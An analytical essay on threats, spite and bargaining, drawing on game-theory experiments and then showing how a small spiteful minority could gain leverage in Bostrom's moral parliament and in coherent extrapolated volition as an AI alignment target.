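The victim doesn't have to be certain that the threat will be carried out, either. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, analyses a victim who can resist or comply and a threatener who can then punish or not. He says the threatener's problem is to make his threat plausible *enough*. Suppose Alice and Bob have already split the 100 units evenly, and he demands 25 more to leave the barn alone. Complying leaves her better off on average than resisting if she thinks the chance of losing 60 units in a fire is above 25/60, or about 42%. If he asks for only 6 units, the threshold falls to 10%.

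It is harder to say how Bob could persuade her. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling writes about war that saying one would fight doesn't make it true, and that others may not believe it even when it is. Bob might hand the matches to an agent with orders to use them, or stake his reputation on carrying out the threat.

Abreu and Pearce show that a player can gain from a reputation for stubbornness. In their model, two equally patient players can hurt or spare each other in every period until they sign a binding contract. Each player is probably calculating, but there is a small chance that he is one of various stubborn types who follow a fixed plan. One of these types demands the share that Nash's theory would give him and carries out Nash's threat in every period until he gets it. A calculating player can secure almost all of that share by imitating this type, even as the chance of stubbornness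 shrinks towards zero.

For Bob, this would mean harming Alice a little every week, taking a loss himself each time, until she gives in. He couldn't do this by burning a barn, since it burns only once. The binding contract also matters, because Alice has to know that the damage will stop once she has paid. Abreu and Pearce note that without such contracts, a very wide range of divisions remains possible even when some players may be stubborn.

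### What people do with a nuclear option

Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, tested a threat of this kind on 742 online participants. Pairs had up to a minute to split 100 tokens, could communicate only by exchanging proposals, and could not agree on an exactly equal split. If they failed to agree, each got a fallback payment of between 30 and 60 tokens, which both knew in advance. In one version, player B could then press a red button that cut A's payment to zero and B's to 9. In another, B could press the button only after arming it during the talks, where A would see it. Partners changed every round, and A learned only at the end of the experiment whether B had pressed the button, so nobody could build a reputation.

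A player B who cares only about tokens would never press the button. The spite needed to press it depends on the fallbacks. If A would have had 60 tokens and B 30, B gives up 21 to destroy 60, which by Bob's formula requires a spite weight above 0.35. If A would have had 30 and B 60, the weight has to be above 1.7. Participants pressed the button more often in situations like the first, but 85% of the B players never pressed it, and more than 97% of all encounters ended without it.

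In most situations, participants overestimated how often B would press the button after a failed negotiation, so A players had much less to fear than they thought. Participants expected B to press it even more often when B had to arm it first, but this requirement didn't change what B players did.

When the two sides agreed, B tended to get better terms than in a control group without the button. In the version with arming, A players raised their offers by about 8 tokens after B armed the button. But some B players then lost tokens by pressing it, and others got A to agree to splits that gave the pair less in total than their combined fallbacks. Averaged over all situations, the button lowered A's earnings by 2.5 tokens in the version without arming and made no significant difference to B's.

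The button was also wasteful. On a scale where 0% is the total tokens from the worse of agreeing and not agreeing, and 100% is the total from the better, pairs in the control group averaged 84%. Pairs with a button averaged 57%, or 53% if B had to arm it.

These gains for B are far below what Nash's model predicts for binding threats. In the 60–30 situation, an even split of the surplus gives B 35 tokens without the button. If B could commit to pressing it, the fallbacks would become 0 for A and 9 for B, and B would get 54.5. His actual payoff rose by about 2 tokens in the first version and about 7 in the second, roughly as one would expect if A players thought the threat might be real but probably wasn't.

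Spite doesn't seem to have been the main reason the threat was credible. When asked why they had pressed the button, only 12% of those B players said they wanted to end up ahead of A. Retaliation (29%), curiosity (26%) and anger (22%) were all more common. People may not know or admit their motives, but A has as much reason to give way to an angry B as to a spiteful one, provided the anger lasts until the talks have failed.

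### How far people exploit a better fallback

Threats may also earn less than the formula predicts because people do not make full use of the fallbacks, even when nobody doubts them. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, had subjects bargain against a series of opponents, with unequal disagreement payoffs drawn at random for each round. Both players knew these payoffs and the amount to be divided. Subjects responded only about half as much as theory predicted, both to their own disagreement payoff and to their opponent's. Where an extra token of fallback should have added half a token to a player's share, it added about a quarter.

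Anbarci and Feltovich found this in two games, one in which the players only made demands and one in which they bargained freely. The result was the same in early and late rounds, so inexperience is not a good explanation. Moderate changes in the stakes did not affect it, and risk aversion cannot explain it either.

The control group in the nuclear-option experiment fits this pattern. With fallbacks of 30 and 60, the stronger player should have got 65 tokens but got about 60, barely more than the fallback. The weaker player therefore took almost the whole surplus, and the stronger player could hardly have accepted less.

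If people responded to threats in the same way, Bob's power to burn the barn would gain him 12 or 13 units instead of 25. This is only a rough guess, because the experimenter set the fallbacks in these experiments, and Alice may well concede less to someone who has made her fallback worse on purpose. A rule that computes the division from a formula will give Bob the full 25 units if it uses his threatened outcome as the disagreement point.

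### Whether power should count

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite thought that a fair arbitrator should take such advantages into account. In a lecture published in 1955, he considered two neighbours, Luke, who plays the piano, and Matthew, who plays the trumpet. They can hear each other through the wall and are free to play only at the same hour. Each would most like to play while the other is silent. If they can't agree, Matthew would rather they both play than neither, but Luke would prefer silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, which would bother Luke more than him. Braithwaite recommended that Matthew play on 27 evenings for every 16 of Luke's.

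John Rawls objected that dividing things according to threat advantage is not justice. Matthew gets more evenings to play because he minds the noise less, which seems to have nothing to do with what he deserves or needs. The objection is stronger in Bob's case, because Matthew enjoys playing the trumpet, whereas Bob has no use for a burnt barn and threatens to burn it only to get paid not to.

The usual reply is that the powerful will not accept a settlement that ignores their power. Kalai and Kalai make a related point about voluntary arbitration, where the outcome has to suit the incentives of the people considering it.

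But this reply supports less than it seems to. Suppose an arbitrator ignores the barn and offers Bob 50 units. If Bob refuses and burns the barn, he ends up with −10, so he is better off accepting. The same is true if he has a spite weight of 0.2, since his utility is then 40 if he accepts and 2 if he burns the barn. The threat lowers the least that a Bob without spite should be willing to accept, from zero to −10. The need for acceptance therefore sets a minimum for each side, and many divisions lie above both.

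Bob has a reason to turn down 50 units from an arbitrator only if he expects to get more by dealing with Alice directly. If he could get 75 from her that way, he would have little reason to go to an arbitrator who offers 50. That would require Alice to believe his threat and to give in to it.

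## Adopting, feigning or delegating spite

At a spite weight of 1, the Nash solution gives Bob 75 of the 100 units instead of 50. A Bob who cares only about his own share would want those extra 25 units just as much. He could claim to be spiteful, become spiteful, hire a spiteful agent to bargain for him, or make Alice pay him not to become spiteful.

### Lying about preferences

Economists have mostly studied this kind of lying without spite, in cases where people can gain by lying about their attitude to risk. Suppose Alice's utility from *x* units is √*x*, so a sure 25 units are worth as much to her as a coin toss for all 100. Bob's utility is simply his number of units. The Nash product √*x* × (100 − *x*) is largest when Alice gets 33 units. If she claims to be as indifferent to risk as Bob, she gets 50.

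*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) contains the classic result on such lies. As *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) describes it, each party does best to report as little risk aversion as its ranking of the outcomes allows, whatever the other reports. If both do so when dividing a single good, they split it equally, so in this example lying raises Alice's share from a third to a half.

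This assumes that the parties may understate their aversion to risk but may not claim to enjoy risk. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, sees no reason why someone willing to lie would respect that limit. Without it, no single report is best whatever the other party does. Gómez assumes that the parties toss a coin for everything if they claim too much for both claims to be met. Any division that both truly like at least as much as the coin toss can then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by changing its report alone. In one of his examples, which works like the one above, Alice can end up with anything from 25 to 50 units, and whoever can commit to a report first chooses the amount.

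Lying can also have fairly benign results when there are several goods and people can misstate which ones they want. Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) shows that the equilibria of the lying game include the division that would result if both parties had equal budgets and bought what they really wanted at market prices. But Kıbrıs warns that lying can also lead to wasteful outcomes, where both parties would prefer a different division.

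None of this is very reassuring about spite, because in these models the parties report only what they want for themselves. Suppose the rule instead asks Alice and Bob for their spite weights and uses their answers to compute the Nash solution. If Alice truthfully reports 0, Bob can cut her share to 25 units by reporting 1 or to 5 by reporting 9, and there is no limit on the weight he can report.

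The rule could cap the reported weight at, say, 0.9. Each party's share then rises with its own report whatever the other reports, so both report 0.9 and get 50 units each. Crawford and Varian found the same pattern for risk. But the cap doesn't protect honest people. If Alice reports 0 and Bob reports 0.9, she gets 26 units.

Without a cap, the party that commits first has the advantage, as in Gómez's game. If Bob reports 9, Alice can get at most 10 units, by reporting 1/9. If both exaggerate too much, they lose 100 units that both actually wanted. Had their spite weights really been that high, no division would have been acceptable to both anyway.

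The lie is also hard to spot because a spiteful Bob and a selfish Bob rank every division of the 100 units in the same order, from the largest share for Bob to the smallest. They differ only in whether they prefer a small share to both parties getting nothing.

### Becoming spiteful

If Alice can tell that Bob is only pretending to be spiteful, he might do better to actually become spiteful. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, show that in almost every game in a broad class, some distortion of a player's preferences gets him more of what he originally wanted. The distortion affects him by changing both what he does and how the other player responds.

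One of their examples has two players whose payoffs resemble the profits of competing firms. With convenient numbers, a firm that produces *q* units while its rival produces *r* earns

(100 − *q* − *r*/2) × *q*

If neither owner is spiteful, each produces 40 units and earns 1,600. Heifetz and colleagues use this example to study overconfidence, but spite works in much the same way. If Bob has a spite weight of 0.1 towards Alice's profits, he produces about 41 units, because his extra output lowers her price. This would reduce his profit by about 1 if Alice still produced 40. But if she knows about his spite, she expects the extra output and produces slightly less, which raises his profit by about 5, so he earns about 4 more than he would without spite.

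This works so generally because a selfish Bob was already producing the amount that was best for him, so producing slightly more or less hardly changes his profit. Alice's output was not at the level that was best for Bob, so even a small change in it affects his profit noticeably. But Bob loses more profit from the distortion as it gets larger. With a spite weight of 1, he would produce 50 units and earn about 1,560, less than he earned without spite.

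The distortion that benefits Bob is sometimes altruism. If each firm's output made the other's product easier to sell, a little altruism would raise Bob's profit and a little spite would lower it. In the Nash solution, spite benefits Bob, and more spite benefits him more as long as a deal is still possible, because he never has to act on it.

People can't usually choose their preferences, but advantageous preferences may spread without being chosen. Heifetz and colleagues describe a population in which people with higher payoffs become more common because they leave more descendants, attract imitators, or take part in more dealings. If people can observe each other's preferences, such a population will almost never settle on pure self-interest.

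The condition about observing preferences matters because if Alice doesn't know that Bob has become spiteful, she keeps producing 40 units and he loses 1. Heifetz and colleagues cite several models in which self-interest survives when preferences are completely hidden. In their own example, some distortion persists when players get only noisy signals of each other's preferences.

A take-it-or-leave-it offer shows how reliable the signal has to be. Suppose Alice offers 30 of the 100 units to anyone she thinks is selfish. If Bob acquires a spite weight of 1, he will refuse anything below 50. When she recognises his spite, she offers him 50 and he gains 20 units. When she doesn't, she offers 30, he refuses, and he loses the 30 he would otherwise have had. So Bob gains on average only if she recognises his spite more than 60% of the time.

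If many people are spiteful, Alice may offer everyone 50 to be safe. But then a selfish Bob also gets 50, without having to become spiteful.

### Hiring someone spiteful

Bob could keep his own preferences and send someone with different ones to negotiate for him. Heifetz and colleagues trace the general idea to Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 discussed the commitment value of following a decision rule. Later economists, including Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai in 1991, built models of this kind of delegation. The result about distorted preferences applies here too, because it makes no difference to the other player whether those preferences are Bob's or his agent's. Heifetz and colleagues conclude that hiring such a delegate is beneficial in almost every strategic interaction.

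A contract can have the same effect as hiring a malicious agent. Suppose Bob promises an agent 10% of the amount by which his share exceeds Alice's, and the agent has to pay Bob at the same rate if it falls short. The agent then has the preferences Bob would have with a spite weight of 1, and will refuse any offer that gives Bob less than half. Under the Nash solution, the agent obtains 75 units and keeps 5 as commission, which leaves Bob with 70.

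Alice might suspect that Bob is bluffing and offer 40 units. The agent would refuse, because he would lose 2 units by accepting. But Bob would waive the 2 units to get the 40, and Alice knows this. The contract therefore helps Bob only if Alice can see it and Bob can't change it later. An agent with a real grudge would be harder to buy off, but Bob could still dismiss the agent and accept the offer himself.

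Alice can also hire an agent on the same terms. The only deal that both agents will then accept is an even split, so Bob is back where he started, with a greater risk that the talks will fail. (The agent could also be an AI system, a case discussed later.)

Laboratory evidence on delegation only partly supports the theory. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, tested it in the ultimatum game. Proposers got a larger share when a delegate acted for them, whether they had to use one or chose to. But the gain didn't come from commitment, so the theory doesn't explain it. Perhaps people resent a low offer less when it comes from a hired agent.

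The responder's position is closer to Bob's, because a responder gains from appearing ready to refuse. Delegation lowered the responder's share when proposers couldn't observe his arrangement with his delegate, because they expected a delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. That seems reasonable, since a delegate has no personal stake in the quarrel. So if Bob hires an agent on secret terms, he may look less spiteful than if he had negotiated himself.

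Fershtman and Gneezy note that economists disagree about secret contracts. Michael Katz argued in 1991 that such contracts can't serve as a commitment, but Fershtman and Kalai showed in 1997 that under some conditions even unobserved delegation can affect the outcome of an ultimatum game. The experiment suggests that unobserved delegation can affect the outcome, but in a way that works against someone trying to look tough.

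Delegation doesn't always help, even when theory predicts that it will. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two competing firms chose whether to reward their managers for profits alone or to add a bonus for sales. A sales bonus works like mild spite, since it makes a manager produce more than would maximise profit in the hope that the rival will cut back. Theory predicted that owners would choose the bonus, but they rarely did. They were right not to, because managers with different contracts didn't behave as the theory assumed.

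### Demanding payment to stay harmless

Bob's remaining option is to threaten to become spiteful, or to hire the spiteful agent, unless Alice pays him. He doesn't need any way to harm her himself, because if the rule counts spite, it will take units from her once he carries out the threat.

Whether this is a threat or a warning depends on what he would do if she refused. Suppose a spite weight of 1 would get him 75 units if they reached a deal, but would also make the talks more likely to fail. If the talks failed, both would get nothing. With a 20% failure rate, he would average 60 units, more than the 50 he has now, so he would become spiteful anyway and is only warning her. With a 40% failure rate, he would average 45. If he cares about units, he would then rather stay as he is, so he is making a threat. He breaks even at a failure rate of one third.

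Above that rate, Bob is making a real threat, and it works like the threat to burn the barn. With a failure rate of 40%, carrying it out would lower Alice's average from 50 units to 15 and Bob's from 50 to 45, so she would lose 35 and he would lose 5. If he could bind himself to carry out the threat, then under Nash's theory, he would gain half the difference between those losses, or 15 units, without anyone having to become spiteful. The division would be 35 units for Alice and 65 for Bob.

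If Bob can't bind himself, Alice should refuse, since he has no reason to make himself worse off. But she may not know the failure rate he expects, or how much he already dislikes her. She also has to consider that if she pays, Bob can make the same demand before their next negotiation, and other people may hear that it worked.

### Would he have done it anyway?

Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) helps explain why Alice's problem is so hard. It discusses a friendlier kind of bargain, made possible by people's different moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian for the sake of animals, and her friend Paul gives money to fight poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if he stops eating meat.

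Each of them has to believe that the other is keeping the agreement, which Ord calls factual trust. They can get it by asking for receipts, or by putting money in escrow that they lose if they cheat. But Victoria also has to believe that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, and Paul has to believe that she wouldn't have made the donations anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust. Receipts can't provide it, and he thinks contract law can't help either. Paul himself may not know whether he would have given up meat without the agreement.

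If Alice pays Bob to leave her barn alone, she can easily check that it is still standing, but not whether he would have burnt it if she hadn't paid. She has the same problem if she pays him not to become spiteful. In both cases, the result looks the same whether he was bluffing or sincere. The worry is that Bob will charge for not doing something he would never have done, much as Paul might take credit for a good deed he would have done anyway.

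Counterfactual trust is rarely a problem in ordinary shopping. Ord points out that a greengrocer is very unlikely to give his vegetables away, so his customers needn't wonder whether they could have had them for free. Bob's motives are much less obvious. Few people burn barns for no reason, so Alice should start out doubtful if he is a stranger. She would have more reason to believe a neighbour who had been feuding with her for twenty years, which gives Bob a reason to keep a feud going.

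Ord suggests that counterfactual trust is easiest over short periods and between friends or people of known moral character, who can believe each other's sincere judgments about what they would have done. This doesn't help Alice much, because she would have to rely on the sincerity of a man who benefits from seeming vicious.

She could test him by offering 40 units. If his spite weight is really 1, he will refuse anything below 50. But a selfish Bob might also refuse. He would lose 40 units now, but if others then believed he was spiteful and gave him 75 units in later deals instead of 50, he would recover the loss after two deals. His refusal is therefore good evidence of spite only if nobody he will deal with later can find out about it.

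Kimbrough and Reiss's auctions nearly met this condition, because the winner couldn't tell that anyone had raised the price on purpose. An institution could use similar tests to measure people's spite, but only if the results didn't affect what people got. If Bob knew that a high score would increase his share of the 100 units, he would have a reason to raise the winner's price even if he had no spite.

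The difference between real and feigned spite matters when the talks fail. A selfish Bob can then drop the act and lose only his credibility. A spiteful Bob with access to the barn will give up 10 units to burn it if his weight is above 1/6, and may not regret it. If Bob has instead sent an agent with orders to burn it, he will probably regret it a good deal. So the methods that make Bob most believable also do the most damage when Alice doesn't give in.

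### How often people destroy for nothing

If Alice can't tell what Bob is like, she might start from how common spiteful behaviour is. Economists have measured this in "joy-of-destruction" games, where a player can reduce another's money without gaining any. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (2009), Klaus Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann gave two players the same amount and let each pay to reduce what the other had. They chose simultaneously and only once, so neither player could be retaliating or building a reputation. According to Guha, 10% to 25% of the subjects destroyed the other's money.

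Players destroyed the other player's money significantly more often when that player might have lost it anyway. This possibility may have made destroying the money feel less wrong, though it gave nobody a strategic reason to do so.

Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh had found a similar effect when people played repeatedly. In one version of their game, some money disappeared at random, so players could hide that they had destroyed any. They destroyed money in almost 40% of all decisions, which Abbink and Sadrieh attributed to a visceral pleasure in being nasty. In another version, where everyone could see who had destroyed what, players rarely destroyed money, and victims retaliated immediately.

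Guha also cites a 2001 experiment by Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald in which about two thirds of the subjects paid to destroy other people's earnings. In another, by Ronald Bosman and Frans van Winden, 21% of subjects destroyed their own earnings after learning that someone else would take part of the money. Their response looks at least as much like protest against the taking as like spite.

These figures range from 10% to two thirds, and in the experiment by Watson and colleagues only 8% would pay to harm a stranger. No single number describes how spiteful people are, because much depends on the price, on whether the victim has provoked them, and on whether anyone can find out.

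It is even harder to say what people would do when more is at stake. Someone who destroys a little of a stranger's money in a laboratory might not burn down a neighbour's barn. Joy-of-destruction games also offer players very little to do except destroy, so some may do it just to see what happens, as about a quarter of those who used the "nuclear option" said they had. But players in these games have no history with each other, and real enemies may be much more willing to do harm.

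Suppose Alice nevertheless took 10% to 25% as the chance that Bob would burn a barn worth 60 units. By Ellsberg's reasoning, she should be willing to pay 6 to 15 units to prevent it. A selfish Bob could collect the same amount as a spiteful one, because she can't tell them apart. So the more common real spite is, the more a selfish person can gain by feigning it.

But the experiments with hidden destruction may overstate how much of this spite is useful in bargaining. People destroyed the most when nobody could tell who had done it, whereas Bob can gain a larger share only if Alice knows he is spiteful. When Abbink and Sadrieh's players could see who was destroying their money, they retaliated.

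## How a small spiteful minority can dominate a parliament of delegates

So far, Bob has had leverage because nobody could make a deal without him. In a group of a hundred, the other ninety-nine could outvote him. But one proposed method of settling moral disagreements gives minorities bargaining power even in votes they would certainly lose. It gives the most power to minorities whose wishes frighten everyone else.

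### A vote that the delegates take for a lottery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the method for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral uncertainty towards a solution* (2009), the person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. In Bostrom's example, someone gives egoism a probability of 90% and utilitarianism 10%. This person might live selfishly but donate some income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on other questions to get their way on that one.

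Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists would win every vote, so the utilitarians would have no influence to give up. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if the votes set the odds of a lottery, so that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. This makes them bargain as though every vote mattered. Unknown to the delegates, the option with the most votes always wins, so the person never has to carry out an option that hardly any delegate supports.

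*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea and illustrates it with a woman called Kira, who is choosing dinner. Of her hundred delegates, 40 think that only human welfare matters and want the pork pie. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams and want linguine with clams, 10 care about all animals and want lentil curry, and 20 object only to pork. Because the delegates believe a lottery will decide the outcome, the 40 can't ignore the rest, and the 10 who care about all animals have a reason to bargain against the linguine. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord think it would probably win, although few delegates rank it first.

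The lottery is meant to protect minorities from any group with more than half the votes, which would otherwise be a dictator. Under the lottery, even a large majority has to offer a small group something, because it believes the small group's votes might decide the outcome.

The lottery also determines the disagreement point. If the delegates can't agree, each votes for its own favourite and expects the lottery to pick one of those votes. This is a random-dictator baseline, one of the candidates that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered. Newberry and Ord don't think "random dictator" is a good name for their procedure, because the delegates bargain first and may all vote for a compromise. That is a fair point about the final vote, but what each side will accept as a compromise still depends on what it expects from the lottery.

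### From moral theories to people

Coherent extrapolated volition is AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what an extremely advanced AI should do if its builders were very confident they could give it a complicated goal. The AI would do what most existing people would agree they wanted if they knew everything it knew, had considered all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* (Arbital, 2016) says that coherent extrapolated volition need not amount to a majority vote, since a few people with a strong preference might counterbalance many with a weak one. In Bostrom's parliament, which it cites, delegates who care greatly about one decision can use most of their influence on it. Animal-rights activists would therefore not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. Most people would presumably get little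 out of hurting animals in a future shaped by the AI, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

In that example, the minority wants to stop a harm. Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) shows what happens when the minority wants to cause one:

1. Every person has a delegate who represents their interests perfectly. The delegates vote once, on what kind of AI should take over.
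2. A small number of fanatics consider everyone else a heretic who deserves the worst punishment possible. This is their sincere moral view and not a negotiating tactic. If there is no deal, their delegates vote for the maximum punishment, since they believe that even a few votes give it some chance of winning.
3. The fanatics would give up this small chance in return for a large chance of a lesser punishment.
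4. The heretics' delegates believe in the lottery too, and would rather have the lesser punishment than a small risk of the maximum. The only way they can stop the fanatics from voting for the maximum is to vote for the lesser punishment themselves.

Nearly everyone therefore votes for the lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out. The heretics accept this punishment to avoid a risk that never existed, because the option with the most votes actually wins and the fanatics had only a few votes.

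The lesser punishment can also be severe. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments these minds for 10¹⁵ subjective years. The heretics would still vote for this if the AI could think of something far worse.

A reviewer of Cederborg's post thought a smaller example would be clearer, and suggested one with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. The reviewer gives no numbers, but suppose that cake is worth 1 to each of the other four and a spanking is worth −5. Without a deal, each of them has a four-in-five chance of cake and a one-in-five chance of a spanking, for an expected value of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. If the sadist will settle for the whole cake, they each get 0, so they should let him have it, even though they would have won a straight vote between cake and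 spanking by four to one.

### One per cent against ninety-nine

Yudkowsky put numbers on the problem in a note that he added to the Arbital page in 2023. Suppose that 1% of people would like to create a hell for everyone else. Call the best future for the other 99% heaven, with a value of 1, and let a future that contains nothing for them have a value of 0. If hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, its value is −100. The lottery then gives the 99% an average of

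0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

If the spiteful 1% create hell, the value of the future to the other 99% falls below zero, so the 99% would be better off with nothing. The spiteful 1% can therefore demand all future resources for their own purposes in return for not creating hell, and the others do better by agreeing.

More generally, let the spiteful minority be a fraction *p* of the population, and let hell be *h* times as bad as heaven is good. The others' fallback is (1 − *p*) − *p* × *h*, which is negative whenever

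*h* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

| Spiteful minority | Hell must be worse than heaven is good by a factor of more than | Others' fallback if the factor is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | −9.1 |
| 1% | 99 | −0.01 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.90 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | 0.9999 |

The condition describes a choice between gambles, so nobody has to measure how good heaven is. Someone for whom *h* is 100 would rather have nothing than a 99% chance of heaven with a 1% risk of hell. It doesn't matter how strongly the fanatics feel, as long as they would vote for hell.

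This lets the spiteful get around a safeguard in the parliament. Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament resists fanaticism, in which an improbable theory dominates a decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. A theory's probability fixes its number of delegates, however high the stakes it implies. But the spiteful 1% don't need more delegates, because their leverage comes from how much the other 99% have at stake.

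Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg that this was more than enough reason not to use a random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* (Cederborg, 2024) points out that the flaw had gone unnoticed for many years.

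### How much the minority would get

The figure of −0.01 is the least that the 99% should accept, not necessarily what they would get. The outcome depends on what the minority wants and on how the delegates bargain, which the descriptions of the parliament leave fairly open.

Suppose the spiteful 1% would be just as happy with all the resources as with hell, value smaller amounts in proportion, and get nothing from a future run by the others. Their fallback is 0.01. The two groups' fallbacks add up to zero, so an agreement to divide the resources and create no hell produces a surplus of 1. If the groups bargain as two parties and reach the Nash solution, each gets half of the surplus on top of its fallback, which gives the 1% 51% of the resources. They would take everything only if hell were at least 198 times as bad as heaven is good.

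If every person instead counts as a separate party, so that the Nash rule multiplies everyone's gains together, the minority gets only 1% of the surplus and ends up with 2% of the resources. This is still twice what it would get without a preference for hell. To take everything under this rule, the minority would need a hell 9,900 times as bad as heaven is good.

Both calculations assume that the others can satisfy the minority with resources. If the minority instead values only the others' misery, and its preferences are the exact opposite of theirs, any deal that leaves the others better off than −0.01 is worse for the minority than the lottery. The only possible deal leaves the others at exactly −0.01, whatever the bargaining rule.

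But both sides would then be indifferent between that deal and no deal, and without a deal the 99% would win the real vote and get heaven. Cederborg avoids this tie by assuming that the fanatics prefer a large chance of the lesser punishment to a small chance of the greatest. This seems natural for people who badly want to see at least some punishment, but the argument depends on it, because fanatics who would accept only the maximum punishment would vote for it and lose.

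### How bad hell has to be

The argument does not need infinite or unbounded utilities. A ratio of 100 is finite, and a ratio of 10 is enough for a minority of 10%. But a limit on how bad things can get does protect the others against very small minorities. If hell can be at most 100 times as bad as heaven is good, a group smaller than 1 in 101 can't push the others' fallback below zero. One fanatic among eight billion people would need a ratio of about eight billion.

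The more gruesome version of the thought experiment needs a much wider range of values. For the 99% to accept a lesser punishment worth −100, the maximum punishment has to be worse than −10,099, or about a hundred times as bad as the lesser one. If the lesser punishment is already close to the worst that a person can care about, the heretics should refuse it and take their chances with the lottery. So the claim that a spiteful 1% could take most of the resources rests on weaker assumptions than the claim that it could get everyone else tortured.

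The real ratio is hard to estimate. Yudkowsky describes people's preferences as having "negative skew" if the same resources can do them much more harm than good. Most people would probably agree that the worst torture is worse than the best pleasure is good. But this may be because our bodies evolved to avoid injury, and a very advanced AI might be able to create minds that can be as happy as they can be miserable. If people cared about such minds enough to make heaven as good as hell is bad, spiteful people would need to be half the population to push everyone else's fallback down to zero.

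Even then, a smaller group would gain something. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) describes a man called Bill who thinks everyone else deserves to suffer. If he wants to do only minor harm, he can ask for only a minor concession, but the more harm he wants to do, the more he can ask for. In the formula for the fallback, every increase in *h* lowers the fallback by *p* times as much, so even a little spite gives some leverage.

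### Whether the fanatics are extorting anyone

The heretics seem to be in a similar position to Alice when Bob threatens to burn her barn, although the fanatics are not making a threat as defined earlier, because they would vote for the maximum punishment even if nobody could offer them anything to stop. They also don't have to announce anything, because the other delegates only need to know what they want.

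This makes it harder to solve the problem by policing the negotiations. Newberry and Ord note that most voting systems give voters a reason to misrepresent their preferences, and suggest that in an imaginary parliament one could simply stipulate that delegates don't. That would stop a selfish delegate from pretending to be a fanatic, but it wouldn't affect a real fanatic, whose stated preferences are already sincere. And if people knew in advance that an AI would take its goals from this kind of parliament, anyone who could develop a lasting hatred of everyone else would gain by doing so.

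The minority doesn't have to be spiteful. Yudkowsky's note also covers people whose favourite projects happen to be terrible for others. Suppose 1% of people want to fill the universe with an art form that requires vast numbers of suffering minds. They bear nobody any ill will, but the others dread their project as much as they would dread hell, so the lottery gives them the same leverage as a spiteful 1%. Spite matters because it makes such a clash certain, since spiteful people want whatever the others dread most.

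Cederborg argues that the same problem exists in principle in the parliament's original use, where delegates represent moral theories. Cederborg adds that it would be very surprising if someone took seriously a theory that called for hurting another theory, whereas among billions of people some are certain to want to hurt others. The argument seems right about hostility between theories, but a person could easily give a 1% probability to a theory on which sinners deserve eternal torment, while otherwise being a utilitarian who thinks such torment is the worst thing possible. The utilitarian delegates would then have the same reason to make concessions as the heretics do.

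### Whether extrapolation would remove the spite

Coherent extrapolated volition is supposed to use the preferences people would have if they learned more and thought longer, and many hateful preferences might not survive this. Arbital describes someone who wants revenge on the Capulets but could be talked out of it by a long conversation about what revenge does to civilizations. Another person wants to ban green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, but would change their mind if they discovered how bitter they felt towards people who wear them. People who want heretics to suffer because they think God commands it might stop wanting this if they learned that he doesn't.

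This helps with spite that rests on a mistake, but spite need not rest on a belief that new facts could correct. Some people might reflect on their bitterness and decide it was justified. Knowing more could even create spite. Someone may tolerate his opponents because he assumes they are misinformed, then want them punished once he learns that they understand the facts and still disagree.

Extrapolation would also have to be very thorough. Suppose 10% of people start out wanting a hell for others, and 99 out of 100 of them change their minds. The remaining 0.1% of the population still push everyone else's fallback below zero if hell is 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good. Perhaps nobody would keep such a preference, but a great deal would depend on that claim about human psychology, and there is little evidence for it.

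A better defence is that the original idea was never to satisfy everyone. According to Arbital, the AI should leave a matter alone where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, as with pizza toppings. Nearly everyone would object to being punished, so on this view the fanatics' wishes would have no effect. The trouble comes from using the parliament to settle conflicts the AI might otherwise stay out of. But an AI powerful enough to shape the whole future can't stay out of every conflict, so it needs some rule for weighing a few strong preferences against many weak ones.

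### What happens without the lottery

The obvious fix is to tell the delegates the truth, which is that the option with the most votes wins. The fanatics' votes would then be worthless, and nobody would make concessions to win them.

This brings back the problem that the lottery was meant to solve. Cederborg imagines a majority of 51% who agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. In ordinary politics, the majority would not act on such a weak preference, because persecuting half the population would risk a civil war. A majority that controlled an overwhelmingly powerful AI would run no such risk. If the AI followed the majority, it would hurt the minority as much as possible, even though the majority barely cared about this and the minority cared about avoiding it more than anything else.

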